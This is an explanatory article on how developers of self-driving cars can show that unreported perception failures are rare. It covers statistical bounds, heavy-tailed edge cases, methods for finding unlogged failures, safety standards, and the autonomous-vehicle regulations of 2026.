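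## How can a developer show that unreported failures are rare enough?

Precautions such as driving slower in fog reduce the harm from silent failures, but a developer also has to show that the remaining failures are rare. The simplest evidence is a long stretch of driving in which nobody found a silent failure.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car meets n pedestrians, the encounters are independent, and it fails in none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

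(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 100 encounters without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. (The figure for FAME's 100 scenarios without a false alarm was 3.6% because that calculation used a two-sided interval.) Showing that the rate is at most one in a million takes about three million encounters without a failure, or about 4.7 million encounters if one of them is a failure.

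In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same formula to road deaths. Showing that self-driving cars kill no more people per mile than US traffic did at the time would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet has now passed 200 million miles, so distances of this size are within reach. But the formula assumes that the miles are independent, that the software stays the same and that someone notices every failure. The table shows what three million clean encounters prove when one of these assumptions fails, or when the question concerns a rare event.

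| Three million clean encounters | Usable number | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Spread evenly over ten software versions | 300,000 for the latest | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 passes through each of 30,000 junctions | about 275,000 | 1 in 92,000 |
| The log search finds only a tenth of failures | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Three involved a person with a cart at night | 3 | 63% for such people |

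Strictly, each software version needs its own record. A developer can carry over older evidence by arguing that an update left the relevant behaviour unchanged, but that argument can be wrong. Waymo's taxis began setting off too early beside school buses after an update to a different part of the software.

The third row applies a standard correction for repeated passes through the same junction, n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ], where n is the total number of passes, m is the number of passes per junction and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, here 0.1. A car that handles a junction well once will probably do so again, so a repeat pass adds less information than a pass through a new junction.

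For silent failures, the fourth row is the most important. If a search finds a share s of all failures and finds none in n encounters, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(s × n). A developer cannot calculate s from the logs, because the search results don't include the failures it missed.

### Fixing failures one at a time

The last row of the table leads to Philip Koopman's argument in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). Developers often drive until the car encounters something unexpected, fix the problem and drive on. How well this works depends on how the unexpected events are distributed. The table compares two invented cases in which these events are equally frequent at the start.

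| | A few common kinds | Many rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | Once per million miles | Once per 10 billion miles |
| Surprises per million miles at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Surprises per million miles after 10 million miles of fixes | Under 0.001 | 9.99 |

In the right-hand column, engineers have fixed about 100 problems perfectly, but the car is hardly any safer. This distribution has a heavy tail, which means that rare kinds of problem together make up much of the total. Driving more miles would not help much either, because each new surprise would be a problem nobody had seen before.

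Developers can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how likely the next surprise is to be of a new kind. The chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of surprises. If a log contains 200 surprises and 120 were of kinds seen only once, the next one has about a 60% chance of being a new kind. The estimate covers only surprises that somebody noticed.

Koopman's argument holds for fixes that each cover a single kind of event, but it is weaker for fixes that cover thousands of kinds, such as braking for any solid object in the lane. In the Fail2Drive simulations, planners handled unfamiliar obstacles fairly well when they only had to slow down, which suggests that some fixes do generalise.

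Some failures that look like rare events follow a common pattern. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about vehicles that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or did not respond to flares, smoke and cones. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the agency described this as a "functional insufficiency" and not as a rare edge case. A developer can treat emergency scenes as one problem even though every fire or crash looks different.

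### Finding failures that nobody logged

Developers cannot review every mile by hand, so they search the logs for triggers such as alarms, collisions and disengagements (when a person or the software ends automated driving). A trigger occurs only if someone or something reacts, so if the software fails to detect a ladder beside the road, the search may miss that failure.

Legal recording requirements have a similar gap. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lists 17 occurrences that the system must record, including detected collisions, emergency manoeuvres, requests to a remote operator, system failures and lane changes. The list does not include undetected objects, which the system could hardly record by itself.

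The most direct method is relabelling. People label a random sample of recorded scenes without seeing the car's output, and engineers compare the labels with that output. Because the sample is random, the comparison gives an estimate of the true error rate, which no trigger-based search can provide. Relabelling takes a lot of labour when errors are rare. If the car misses one pedestrian in 10,000, reviewers have to check about 10,000 pedestrians to find one miss.

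A **stronger offline model** can check far more data. It can be larger than any model that fits in the car and can use later frames. A shape that was ambiguous at 60 metres may be clearly a person with a cart at 10 metres, and the model can trace that person back to the earlier frames. But if it learned from the same labels as the car's software, it may miss the same objects.

Comparing two search methods gives a rough estimate of how many failures both overlooked. Suppose reviewers find 40 objects that the vehicle missed in a set of recordings, an offline model finds 50, and 20 objects are on both lists. The model found half of the reviewers' objects, so it probably found about half of all the missed objects, which puts the total at about 100. The two methods together found 70, so about 30 remain undetected. This assumes that the methods are independent. If both tend to overlook dark objects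 at night, more than 30 remain.

In **shadow running**, new software processes live sensor data without controlling the car, and the system saves the moments when its plan differs from what the driver or the current software did. This covers many miles and needs no labels. But a difference does not show which plan was right, and the test cannot show how the new software would handle the results of its own mistakes. If both versions miss an object, such as a ladder, their plans do not differ and the system does not save the moment.

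**Fault injection** estimates s, the share of failures that the search finds. Engineers might delete 200 pedestrians from the detector's output, much as Chakraborty and colleagues removed road users to train SPARQ, and then run their usual search. If it flags 120 of the 200 deletions, s is about 0.6 for errors of this type, and three million clean encounters give a bound of one in 600,000. The figure applies only to the types of error injected, since a search that finds deleted pedestrians may still be poor at finding mislabelled ones. Ferreira and colleagues similarly recommend testing a monitor against every threat that the safety analysis identifies, because it may do well on one and badly on another.

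### What the standards cover

The international standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a lidar that loses power or a program that crashes. For the most critical functions, it sets a target of fewer than 10 dangerous random hardware failures per billion hours. A detector that labels the person with the cart as a cyclist has not malfunctioned in this sense, because every component is working as designed.

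ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes SOTIF as concerned with functional insufficiencies in the design or its implementation. EU law also separates these hazards from malfunctions. The Commission's regulation uses "functional safety" for malfunctions and "operational safety" for hazards without a fault, and its examples of such hazards include missed detections, fog and low sun.

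ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to dangerous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian crosses by day, and tests show that the car yields | Low sun hides a pedestrian, and engineers have recorded the problem |
| **Unknown** | The car would drive safely past an odd billboard that nobody has tested | The car would mislabel a person with a cart, and nobody has noticed |

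Developers try to shrink both cells on the right, which hold the known and unknown hazards. For known hazards, they can change the design, restrict where the car may drive, and test again. For unknown hazards, they need methods that find new scenarios, such as random relabelling or long drives in varied places. When someone finds the cart problem, it moves up to the known hazards, and a successful fix then moves it to the left. The number of unknown hazards will never reach zero, so the standard requires evidence that the remaining risk meets a criterion set beforehand.

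UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 that Koopman helped write, covers how to present such evidence. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its support. It lists hazards and pitfalls that the argument must address, and requires measurements in service to show whether the claims still hold, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for the parts of a road vehicle that use AI, including requirements for training data, testing of trained models and checks after release. None of these documents gives a method for proving that a data set covers everything the car will meet.

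### Where a monitor enters the argument

Hodge and colleagues describe how a safety monitor fits into a safety case. Engineers derive safety requirements for each component from the hazards of the whole vehicle, and independent testers check the trained model against them. The test results hold only under the assumptions made during design, for example about weather or sensor quality. After release, the monitor checks those assumptions. A logged violation may invalidate part of the safety case, and the developer needs a plan for how the vehicle responds immediately and how engineers investigate afterwards.

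In ISO 21448's terms, a monitor can make a known hazard acceptable by triggering a safe response. It may also catch an unknown hazard, since it does not always need to recognise the scenario. But the developer has to support any claim about the monitor's detection rate, and the rule of 3/n applies again. To show that a monitor misses at most 1% of failures, engineers need to test it on about 300 independent failures, and it must catch them all. FAME's simulated test contained 31 failures, and FAME missed two. As with conformal prediction, a detection rate measured this way would not extend to new kinds of failure.

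### The rules in 2026

The UN forum for vehicle rules approved two parallel texts in June 2026. One is a global technical regulation, which the forum established on 24 June with votes from China, the EU, Japan, Britain, the United States and others, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a collection of the forum's documents. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own process for adopting some or all of the regulation, and gives written notice if it cannot.

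The other text, UN Regulation 185, concerns vehicle approvals that participating countries mutually recognise. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), both texts rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring in service than on tests with a pass mark. The draft Sidley examined said the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but it set no measurable limit on errors. It left manufacturers to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable, while authorities could demand audits or further tests. This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but the result depends on how well an authority can question the manufacturer's argument.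 The details are still developing, and a UN working group's agenda for 7–11 December, posted by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), includes SOTIF assessments and end-to-end systems.

The EU's 2022 regulation requires a fully automated vehicle to recognise the conditions and boundaries of its operational design domain (ODD), respond when a condition no longer holds, and anticipate exits from the ODD. The vehicle must stop in a safe state at a boundary. The conditions include rain and snow, fog, time of day, light, lane markings, type of road and, where relevant, geographical area.

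None of these checks would reveal that the person with the cart is outside the training coverage. Other parts of the regulation still require the vehicle to detect pedestrians and obstacles and the manufacturer to demonstrate operational safety. But the manufacturer also sets the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data and the performance of careful drivers where such data exist.

EU rules are stricter for automated valet parking, a small domain with speeds of no more than 30 km/h. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds a requirement that the car avoid all collisions with road users and obstacles in its path, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. The tests place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's way at points such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. But the manufacturer specifies that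 object, so even this test checks a known scenario.

Britain is still writing its rules. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously "safely and legally". According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the principles that will guide this test must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, and for safer British roads overall. The government published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026. It expects the full framework by late 2027 (Beyond the Vote, 2026). Until the principles are final, it is unclear how much evidence on undetected operating limits an applicant will need.

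The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving, so no federal rule requires a driverless car to detect the edge of its ODD. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists eight planned rule changes, but these adapt existing vehicle standards to automated driving. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance, last updated in 2017. An October 2026 outline posted by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) includes possible chapters on safety cases, validation and continuous monitoring. For now, federal oversight depends heavily on incident reports, investigations and recalls.

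Under the UN regulation on driver assistance, systems help only within their "system boundaries", and drivers remain responsible and must monitor both the road and the system at all times (UNECE, 2024). The law therefore makes drivers responsible for catching silent failures, but it does not help them notice those failures any faster.

### Published safety cases and their critics

Waymo set out its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). The central claim is that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and the supporting evidence covers its architecture, behaviour and operation in service. Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, published a safety case framework in 2021. In 2025 it announced that it had completed the case for driverless trips between Dallas and Houston.

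Developers have good reason to work this way, because no company can drive hundreds of millions of miles with each software version before releasing it. They have to combine road data with simulation, analysis and reasoning about what an update changed. A written argument also lets reviewers see assumptions that they couldn't see in a crash rate. If a company claims that its monitor detects heavy fog, for example, a reviewer can ask to see the test.

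Critics object that outsiders mostly see the structure of the argument and little of the evidence. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned in 2011 that people who write a safety case tend to seek support for the conclusion they need. She recommended that they try to show the system is unsafe instead. Her concern applies especially to silent failures, because a team that does not look for them can present a clean record.

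Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen raise a different objection in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They argue that a lower average risk than human drivers is not enough, because a fleet could reduce total deaths and still put pedestrians at greater risk or drive in ways that would be considered negligent in a person. Industry has often aimed for lower average risk. For example, an older white paper published by BMW Group presents validation as a way to demonstrate a "positive risk balance", meaning less harm overall.

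How strict the safety standard is depends on which drivers the vehicle is compared with. EU law defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations. Britain's benchmark of a careful and competent driver is more demanding than an average that includes drunk and distracted people. Under either standard, a good overall record could still conceal poor performance around people pushing carts at night.

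Developers could answer part of the criticism without revealing their designs. Suppose Waymo reported that reviewers had relabelled 300,000 randomly chosen night-time encounters with pedestrians and found no dangerous misses. The rate of such misses would then be below about one in 100,000, provided the encounters were independent and the reviewers overlooked nothing. The company could test the reviewers by hiding known errors in the sample and publishing how many they found.
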